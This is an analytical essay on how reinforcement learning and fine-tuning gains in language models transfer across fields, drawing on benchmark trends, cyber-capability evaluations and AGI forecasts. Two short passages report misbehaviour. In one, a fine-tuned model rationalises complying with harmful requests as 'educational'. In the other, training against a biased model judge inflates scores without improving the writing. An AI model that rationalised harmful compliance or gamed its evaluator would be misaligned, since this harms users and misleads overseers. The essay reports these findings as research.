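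Later studies differ on which fields transfer well. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on the same six kinds of task. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0, and mathematics was among the fields that helped others least. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics was the most helpful source. The guaranteed minimum scores calculated in that paper improved on the base model in nine of twelve pairs of fields. The change ranged from a gain of 25.9 points on general reasoning after mathematics training to a loss of 4.0 on mathematics after training on database queries. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that training on mathematics caused a small but persistent loss in other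 fields, and that the gap between mathematics and those fields widened as training continued.

The contradictions probably come from differences in base models, tests and answer formats. These contradictions make any single figure for "transfer from mathematics" unreliable. Training on varied data helps more consistently. Cheng and colleagues found that training on a mixture of all six fields generally did as well as training on the target field alone, although the mixture also contained six times as many examples. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on a mixture of sources beat training on any one source for every target.

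### Fine-tuning can transfer too

The slogan about memorising and generalising has not held up well. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the earlier result by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass through 20,480 mathematics solutions. Mathematics scores improved, while scores in other subjects rose little or fell. The researchers then continued for eight passes, and scores in several other subjects fell at first, recovered, and ended well above the base model's.

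| Fine-tuning data | AIME24 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Countdown, an arithmetic game, with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |

The Countdown result is the most surprising, because a toy game can't have taught the model any chemistry. The model's better science score probably came from habits such as checking a step and abandoning an approach that isn't working, which is good evidence that some reasoning habits are general. The same training also made the model less safe, because it learned to justify complying with harmful requests, for example by reasoning that they were "for educational purposes".

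Hou and colleagues found another reason earlier comparisons had favoured RL. In their RL runs, the model made eight attempts at each problem, whereas fine-tuning usually received one solution per problem. When they gave fine-tuning as many attempts as RL had used, about 138,000 including failures, it transferred as well as RL. When 10% of the solutions in the fine-tuning data came from a larger model, fine-tuning did better than RL. The larger datasets contained more of the rare solution methods, which the fine-tuned models used on other subjects.

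However, the other 90% of the solutions in that mixture came from a model that had already been trained with RL. The experiment shows that a model can gain the benefits of RL by imitation, but a developer would still have to run RL first to produce the data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common view that fine-tuning teaches basic reasoning habits and RL refines them.

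### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Agents have a harder time with transfer because a new environment changes the available actions as well as the subject. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL in one of five environments at a time: an online shop, a search engine, household chores, a grid world and a crafting game based on Minecraft. On average, success rose by 41 points in the training environment but only 3.4 points in the other four.

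That small average combines gains and losses. Training with the search engine raised success in the online shop from 28.6% to 47.1%, because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training in the grid world lowered success in the shop to 10.3%, because the grid world lists the valid actions at every step and the agent had come to depend on that list.

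In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had been fine-tuned on data covering three of their four environments, then trained it with RL in one environment at a time. Success fell in all 12 combinations of training environment and unfamiliar test environment. For example, training in the online shop cut success at household chores from 21.9% to 17.0%. The losses may have been more widespread than in the Qwen experiment because the initial fine-tuning had taught the model skills that later training could erase.

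Surface similarity predicted transfer poorly. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved the model's performance in a simulated laboratory better than training on household chores did, although the chores look much more like laboratory work. Liu and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to the training environments, such as the colour of a wall. With these distractions, the agent trained in the shop scored 25.8% on household chores, slightly above its score before training. Having to pick out relevant information seems to make an agent rely less on the quirks of one environment.

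Training in several environments avoids much of the damage. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent in the shop and then in the crafting game, it became good at the game and its success rate in the shop hardly changed, going from 86.5% to 86.3%. Specialised training therefore doesn't have to erase earlier skills, but developers will only notice losses if they test for them.

### One attempt or many

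A higher score after RL can mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now solves more reliably the ones it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so its pass@64 is 96%. The average over a test depends on how successes are spread across problems, so pass@1 and pass@64 can move in opposite directions. In this invented test with two problems, RL makes the model reliable on one and useless on the other:

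| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 98% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL models did better than their base models in mathematics, programming and problems with images when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL version did.

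With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems, the base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. They concluded that RL had taught the models nothing fundamentally new. Unlike RL, which depends on the model's own methods, fine-tuning can teach a model the methods of a stronger one. A model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems at every number of attempts.

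### Does longer training add abilities?

The best-known reply, *ProRL* (2025), argued that other researchers had stopped RL too early. According to Cheng and colleagues, it showed that prolonged training can produce strategies the base model never reaches even with extensive sampling, particularly in areas where that model starts out weak. Their own results are consistent with this. RL increased the number of logic puzzles about who lives in which house that their models could solve within many attempts, and such puzzles are probably rare in pretraining data. On AIME, the 7B base model caught up with its RL version at 64 attempts, but the 32B base model never did.

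Results from 2026 are still mixed. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a one-billion-parameter model during RL on GSM8K. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge before RL. That is fair for most of the problems, but the share solved within 256 attempts should not have risen if RL only made some existing solutions more likely at the expense of others. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), Qwen3-14B's first-try accuracy rose by 2.1 points, while the share it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

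The number of problems a model can solve may stay roughly constant while the set of problems changes. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that standard RL made 5.4% of problems newly solvable and lost 6.3% of those the base model could solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) focuses on problems that the base model had failed 256 times, and finds that a meaningful share became solvable during RL. Some of these gains could be luck. If the base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and would probably solve the problem in a second set of 256 without any training. In another of the paper's experiments, which provides stronger evidence, training only on the problems hardest for the base model raised pass@256 on difficult tests above the base model's.

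*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail even with 256 attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99% per step, it completes the task 37% of the time. The model has learned no new steps, but it can now complete a task it almost never could before. For long tasks, the difference between a new ability and greater reliability may matter less than the dispute suggests.

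This only works if the base model can already do the steps. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this with artificial tasks, so the researchers knew exactly what each stage of training had taught. Models needed at least a little exposure to an unusual context in pretraining to generalise their reasoning to it. With the same total computation, adding a training stage between pretraining and RL improved results on hard, unfamiliar tasks by 10.8% over RL alone.

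A model that loses the ability to solve problems it rarely solved before can also become less useful in practice. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that these are the problems on which repeated attempts are worth paying for. Someone with a program that checks proofs can run a model a thousand times and keep the one proof that works, whereas a better first attempt is more useful for a single reply to an email.

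### Why frontier models may differ

Anthropic trains on thousands of RL environments, while most of these experiments use between one and six fields or environments. Few tricks, such as relying on a list of valid actions, would work across thousands of environments, so training on that many could produce more transfer. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B did better on mathematics after training on 20,000 artificial programming problems in four environments than after training on 25,000 real contest problems. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) warns against counting more tasks under the same rules as more environments, so a developer's count of environments may overstate their variety.

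Larger models may also learn more general lessons from the same data. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned models on long mathematics solutions, a 14B model's programming score rose by 17.6 points and an 8B model's by only 1.9. Models weaker than the 8B one tended to copy the length of the solutions but not the habits that made them work.

There are equally good reasons to expect less transfer at the frontier. A base model gains a lot from its first RL because it learns to answer in the right form and reason at length. These skills help on almost every test, but a model can learn them only once. Yin and colleagues found that just 1,000 training prompts produced most of the gain on tests with checkable answers. A frontier model that has already trained on thousands of environments may therefore improve little on other tasks when it trains on one more.

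Many of the experiments also rely on Alibaba's Qwen models, which improve unusually easily with RL. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which even random or incorrect rewards improved Qwen's math performance, while other model families benefited much less. Some of the transfer in Qwen may therefore reflect its pretraining data.

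## Progress in programming, writing, vision and everyday work compared

Outsiders can compare how fast finished models have improved at different kinds of work, though they can't retrain a frontier model on one subject to see what happens to the others. Companies began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024 and aimed much of it at mathematics and programming. If that training taught models something general, progress should also have sped up on tasks it didn't target.

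### Three measures sped up and one did not

In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests had sped up. It also examined a fourth measure, from WeirdML, a collection of unusual machine-learning problems for which the model has to write a working program. Epoch fitted eight curves to the history of each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first result, and the fitting procedure chooses the other values.

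| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a new pace |
| A line with at most one bend | Straight on each side of the bend | One change of pace at most |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
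| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Growth that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at time t₀ |

For the time horizon, y is the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line already means exponential growth in minutes.

A flexible curve nearly always fits old data better than a straight line, even if the extra bend doesn't reflect a real change in the trend. Epoch therefore ranked the curves by how well they predicted later results. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of the models that followed. It then added the next model and repeated the process. Epoch had decided beforehand to rely mainly on the errors over the following six months. It also ran the test with the data prepared in four ways, one of which prevents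 a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

On the three measures where progress sped up, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, and the reasoning models' line was two to three times as steep. Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch doesn't give a precise growth rate. The cause of the speedup is also uncertain because, within a few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and used more computation for each answer. Comparing the two lines can't separate the effects of these changes.

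A single straight line best predicted progress on WeirdML, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent RL has not focused on work under such tight limits, which would explain why progress did not speed up. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change of pace.

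A steady pace can still be fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon on these problems rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). On METR's newer tasks, the doubling time from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was almost the same, at 4.9 months. The comparison is rough because the WeirdML horizons rely on language models' guesses of how long a typical AI researcher would need, rather than on timings of people. If those guesses were too high for the hardest problems, the estimated growth is too high as well.

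The WeirdML results therefore partly support both views. Models kept improving on an unusual test that developers had probably not targeted, as expected if some of the gains are broad. The acceleration that came with reasoning models appeared only on measures dominated by mathematics and programming, which fits the view that RL brings narrow gains. Better pretraining doesn't fully explain the steady improvement on WeirdML, since OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed for most of those years, although other companies' models may have held many of the WeirdML records. Some of what models learned in post-training probably also carried over to WeirdML.

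### Programming

Programming is the easiest of these fields to measure because a program can run the model's code and test it, but a single test can give a misleading picture of progress. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long tasks done through typed commands, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% and GPT-6 Astra around 57.9%, according to MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents. On the software-engineering test in OpenAI's launch comparison, the same two models were less than three points apart.

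Epoch AI also computes versions of its index for single subjects. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index. It scored 164 on the software-engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167, although it led Fable 5.1 on the full index by 166 to 164.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar profile. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first on a test of work in 11 specialised fields but calls it bad at software engineering. This resembles "Claudiness", the second component of benchmark scores, on which the models with the most extreme scores were all from 2024 and 2025. A similar difference in late 2026 makes that pattern less likely to have been a fluke, and suggests that a company's priorities keep affecting what its models are good at.

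Benchmark problems come with clear instructions and tests, which everyday programming often lacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's coding agents handle work assigned by its own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents worked without human help to finish an estimated 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of jobs that involved writing code for running and serving models.

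The gap isn't necessarily a sign of separate abilities. Serving code has to be correct and fast on particular hardware, so it may simply be harder than watching a training run. To show that the agents have a specific weakness, OpenAI would need to compare jobs that are equally hard for people. It does group tasks by the time a person would need, though not in the published comparison between those two kinds of work:

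| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. The figures would overstate the improvement if researchers learned which tasks suit the agents, or understate it if they became more ambitious in what they assigned. The success rates are also OpenAI's estimates, so they are less exact than benchmark scores.

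### Writing

Evaluators can't test an essay by running it, as they can with a program, so they have to ask people which of two texts is better. The most careful studies hide who wrote each text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and leading AI models imitated the styles of award-winning authors in short passages. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writers' passages when the models worked from prompts alone. After the researchers fine-tuned the model behind ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passages for both stylistic fidelity and writing quality.

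The result is fairly clean evidence for the narrow view. A model trained on an enormous amount of literature still needed extra training on one author to imitate that author convincingly. But the extra training was tiny compared with pretraining, so the model presumably already had most of the skill. The study also used models from 2025 and covered imitation in short passages, which is only a small part of writing.

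Human experts are slow and expensive, so many evaluations use a language model as the judge. Suppose readers like two versions of a letter equally, but the judge picks the one with subheadings 70% of the time. A developer that trains its model to add subheadings would gain 147 Elo points without improving the letters for readers. The problem is worse if the developer trains the model with a reward model that has similar biases, because RL then pushes the writing toward whatever the judge scores highly. People also have biases, but a developer can't have a panel of novelists score a million outputs during training.

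GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase test models on professional documents, using a judge to compare the finished work. The thezvi blog post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 stays ahead of the more expensive Fable 5.2 on both. The judge's taste could explain that lead, but Mowshowitz also finds Opus 5.5 "actively better" for editing and keeps using it for that, while turning to Fable 5.2 for long or difficult jobs.

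In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the management professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to rebuild a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model covered all 35 major works on the syllabus, and Mollick found no major factual errors, but he called the first version "accurate and joyless". When he asked for something beautiful, the model made a children's game about ringing bells. It also confidently explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not noticed any of them itself.

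That pattern resembles the behavior of the research agents, which could list the flaws in their experiment but never abandoned it. In both cases the model could do the work but failed to judge whether it was worth doing that way. Mollick admits he can't always tell a weakness in the model from a difference in taste or a vague request. Kan and colleagues find OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to work with. They blame very heavy RL combined with poor fine-tuning data, but offer no test of that explanation.

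These impressions come from a few experienced users who knew which model they were using. They give reason to doubt that writing has improved as fast as programming, but they are not enough to measure the difference. Measuring it would require repeating the same blind comparison, with the same kind of expert readers, for each new generation of models.

### Vision, computers and robots

Results on visual tests used to fit poorly with the idea that models have a single ability. In the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, models' scores on a picture puzzle were almost unrelated to their average on standard benchmarks, and the second component separated vision from office work.

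The models of 2026 improved at vision as well as many other skills. The most striking gain was GPT-6 Astra's at reading sheet music, which a program can score by comparing the model's transcription with the correct one. Astra's gain at using a computer was smaller. On OSWorld 2.0, which requires a model to operate ordinary software, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took roughly 40 minutes per task, down from 75. These tasks require planning as well as finding the right button, so the score can't separate gains in vision from gains in planning.

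Robots provide a better test of transfer. Anthropic says in its launch announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, that Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models did, even on tasks "on which it has never explicitly been trained". In Anthropic's demonstrations, it unscrewed a bottle cap, solved a puzzle cube and drew a picture. On RoboDojo, a public test in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 beat the other frontier models run with the same software and most of the systems built specifically for robots.

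If capabilities improved only where developers targeted them, a language model should not outperform specialised robot controllers without a large robotics programme behind it. Anthropic also knows better than anyone else what it trained on. But the word "explicitly" does not rule out training on related tasks. Training on three-dimensional design, video or simulated games could teach a model much of what it needs to control a robot, and Anthropic may have done a good deal of that. The gain would then still be transfer, but from related tasks rather than from mathematics or law.

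Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, along with three working electronic devices that the model designed from scratch. A company naturally chooses its best examples for such a page, so a general slowdown in progress on vision or spatial reasoning would be hard to spot there. Independent tests of simple perception, repeated on each new model, would be more informative than another impressive demonstration.

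### Freelance projects and office work

Developers have trained models on many bug reports and exam questions, but on fewer whole jobs that a customer would pay for. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's finished work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

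Mowshowitz considers this the standout result of the release and concludes that Fable 5.2 can do tasks that were previously impossible for AI. That seems right. It doesn't follow that the model became 16 times as capable in a year, because one bad part can spoil a whole project. Suppose a project has 20 parts, the customer rejects it if any part is poor, and the model does each part well with the same probability, independently of the others:

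| Good work on each part | Acceptable projects |
|---|---|
| 83.2% | 2.5% |
| 92.5% | 21% |
| 95.7% | 41.3% |

An improvement from 83% to 96% on each part is enough to produce the whole rise, although real projects don't divide so neatly. The example also fits Anthropic's statement, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, that its earlier model Fable 5 had a larger lead over other models on long, complex tasks.

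The Remote Labor Index is good evidence that progress isn't confined to exam questions, but weaker evidence that skills transfer to work the models weren't trained on. Developers have had a year to train on similar projects since the index became well known, and a single percentage can't show whether the gains were spread over many trades or concentrated in a few. Scores for each type of project would help, particularly for types that developers had little reason to train on.

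Results on other tests of paid work are less dramatic. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that employs Kan and colleagues, built GDPx from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and materials science. Opus 5.5 led with 12% when the firm released the test on 1 November 2026. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%. These scores understate the two newer models' ability because safety filters block some of the tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The firm chose fields in which the strongest models should be most valuable, so the scores are also weak evidence about ordinary clerical work.

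Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index. This is compatible with the freelance results, because a freelance brief has to contain most of what a stranger needs, while an employee can draw on months of conversations about what colleagues want. Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the freelance projects also means that it failed to match the professional on more than half of them.

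Mollick's attempt to have Fable 5.2 start a business falls somewhere between the two. He asked for an income of at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about public parks and water projects before they went out to bid. It read the agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, so the experiment is evidence of planning, research and writing but not of sustained management.

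### Puzzles that nobody has practised

ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games to test whether a model has learned how to learn. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as a test of how efficiently agents learn "unfamiliar interactive environments". At its launch earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the benchmark easily. OpenAI then reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves later models almost no room to improve.

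Part of that score came from the software around the model. MindStudio explains that OpenAI ran Astra with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, while the older models on OpenAI's chart took the test under less favourable conditions. This matters a great deal because the player has to work out the game's rules, and a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to rediscover them each time. OpenAI found that two settings, one that retains reasoning and one that condenses long transcripts, raised the score of the earlier GPT-5.6.

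The adapter is a fair way to test a product that normally keeps its reasoning, but it means readers can't tell from OpenAI's chart how large the improvement between models is. Measuring that would require testing GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with the same adapter and budget.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, described Astra's result as a genuine step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned against treating it as proof of general intelligence. That caution is reasonable, since a developer can generate thousands of small games with hidden rules and train a model on them without copying any from the test. A model trained this way learns a skill that extends beyond any particular game but falls short of a general ability to learn. Astra's near-perfect score is still evidence against the strongest form of the narrow view, that models can do only what they have practised, because the model must work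 out each game's rules for itself.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release to everyone. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many of the same tests.

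Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains much of the disagreement. Some of the published comparisons used the earlier of two versions of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also close to saturated, which hid the difference.

Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index like the ECI. Most of them measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench, for example, describes 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine V8 and measures progress in up to 16 steps toward running any code the attacker wants. On the combined index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025. The 90% interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the lead was almost certainly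 real. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a search for flaws is easy to divide among many attempts. If an old model spots a particular flaw in 1% of attempts, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of finding it. A new model that succeeds in 5% of attempts needs only about 100 for the same chance. Five times the spending would therefore produce the same spike as a fivefold improvement in the model.

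The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview arrived. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, but curl is only one program and may have had few flaws left after so many audits. Epoch thinks the new model's practical advantage was more in judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms, which saves people a lot of checking.

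Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed a similar difference. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The model completed one of these simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. As with the 20-part project, greater reliability at each step helps much more on a long attack than on a short challenge.

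So a model can appear to leap ahead in one field without special training in it. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fit the trend, given the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the versions Anthropic released in June set records in programming, knowledge work, tool use and spatial reasoning as well as cybersecurity. On this reading, general improvement made the model good enough that its attacks usually worked, and cybersecurity drew attention because the consequences were alarming.

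The narrow explanation is also plausible. A program can check whether an exploit works, so Anthropic could have used RL on exploitation more easily than on most other skills. Testing a larger model with no special training in security would help distinguish the two explanations, but no company has released one. The lead did not last. By the autumn, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench.

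### How well each view fits

Converting scores to log-odds shows that gains were uneven between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and also between OpenAI's pair of models. Mowshowitz found that Fable 5.2 barely improved on Opus 5.5 in some tests and improved a lot in others. Launch coverage tends to describe gains as broad. For example, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, called the results impressive across the board.

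| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Gain in log-odds | How evaluators judge the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 37.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 57.9% | 0.84 | Automatic tests |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 65.7% | GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% | 0.32 | Whether the task is complete |
| Sheet music | GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.19 | GPT-6 Astra, 0.84 | 3.11 | Match with the correct transcription |
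| Remote Labor Index | Opus 5.5, about 21% | Fable 5.2, 41.3% | 0.97 | Comparison with a professional's work |
| GDPx | Opus 5.5, 12% | Fable 5.2, 16.4% | 0.36 | Task by task, sometimes pass or fail |
| GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Negative | A judge's preference |

Unequal gains are consistent with a single ability, because the ECI formula gives each test its own slope. But every slope is positive, so a model with more of that ability should do better on every test, apart from noise.

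Reversals in ranking are therefore more informative than differences in size. Fable 5.2 is well ahead of Opus 5.5 on freelance projects but behind it on documents scored by a judge. GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics and on the full index but behind it in software engineering. Neither case is decisive alone, because the judge may have unusual preferences and a three-point gap on Epoch's scale is within the usual uncertainty. Together with the complaints about prose and OpenAI's continuing weakness in software engineering, though, they make it hard to defend the view that a single underlying ability drives all the gains.

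The purely contingent world fits the evidence no better. It does not explain well the steady progress on WeirdML, a language model outperforming most specialised robot controllers, or the results on games whose rules the model had to discover. The developer's training data could still account for each case, but with enough such cases, the data would have to cover so many areas that the gains would no longer be narrow.

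The comparison between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 also complicates the idea that pretraining improves everything while RL improves only what it rewards. If Fable 5.2 differs from Opus 5.5 mainly in having a larger and stronger base model, as 机器之心's report suggests, its advantage should be broad. But the advantage is large on long technical projects, small for what Mowshowitz calls "a thousand household uses", and absent in editing. Opus 5.5 may already do everyday tasks so well that a better base model helps little. That explanation is convincing for a recipe or a short email, but less so for editing, where experienced users still find plenty to correct.

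## What this implies for progress toward general intelligence

Benchmarks cover some kinds of work much better than others, so anyone who uses them to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) has to make assumptions about the work that benchmarks leave out. If gains are narrow, models may have improved very little at that work by the time they have mastered every published test.

### Extending a single trend

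If a single ability drives most of the gains, its past pace is the best available guide to the next few years. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the record score on Epoch AI's ECI rose from 153.1 to 162.5, even as the lead passed from Google's Gemini 3 Pro to four OpenAI models in turn and then to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At the longer-run rate of 14 points a year, the record would rise from GPT-6 Astra's 166 in autumn 2026 to 194 two years later. If each five points corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, those 28 points would multiply it by almost 50, from roughly 33 hours for Astra to about 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks.

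No score on the index corresponds to AGI, so getting a date from this extrapolation requires a further assumption about how much of the rise carries over to other work. Suppose models now do acceptable work on 10% of jobs of a kind no developer has trained for, and the odds of acceptable work double with every five index points that carry over. Going from 10% to 90% would then take 6.3 doublings, or about 32 points that carry over.

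| Share of the index's rise that carries over | Years to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| All | 2.3 |
| Half | 4.5 |
| A quarter | 9 |
| None | Never, unless someone trains for it |

The first row shows the purely deep world and the last row shows the purely contingent one. Most of the transfer experiments had results between these two extremes, though in some the untrained skill got worse. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every benchmark score and still differ by almost seven years on when a model will do this job well.

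### If developers have to train each ability

If capability gains are narrow, the index will keep rising only while developers can pay for the data and practice environments behind each gain. Developers would automate common, profitable and easily checked work early. Other work could lag by many years, and the lag would be hard to predict from an average score.

The lag matters because most definitions of AGI require every important ability. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten abilities a 90% chance of reaching human level by the end of 2029. If all ten depend on one underlying ability, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that all ten succeed is 90%. If they depend on ten independent projects, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real projects share computing power and researchers, so they are not fully independent, but if gains are narrow, reaching human level in all ten is still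 much less likely than reaching it in any one.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a purely narrow outcome, in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but a gap persists between those tasks and real work. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because RL already generalises to some extent in practice.

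John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects weak areas to keep limiting what models can do, especially poor judgement and an inability to check their own work. He says that people greet each new model as AGI, but that it starts to feel dumb after a month or so. Narrow gains would produce that cycle, since users gradually come across tasks that nobody trained the model for, but broad gains could also produce it if users start asking for more. The disappointment alone therefore isn't evidence for either view.

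### How narrow gains could still lead to breadth

A third argument accepts that today's models are narrow and expects breadth anyway. Patel calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, able to solve a famous mathematical problem but not to edit his videos. It is nevertheless better than GPT-3 at basically everything. He expects AI that is good at AI research to compress as much progress as there was between those two models into a single year, and the result to be general in the way that people are. The argument has four steps:

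1. AI becomes as good as the best people at AI research.
2. Research as a whole speeds up, including the parts that AI does badly.
3. The research produces training methods that work for many kinds of task.
4. Each improved model finds further improvements, and the process continues long enough to close the remaining gaps.

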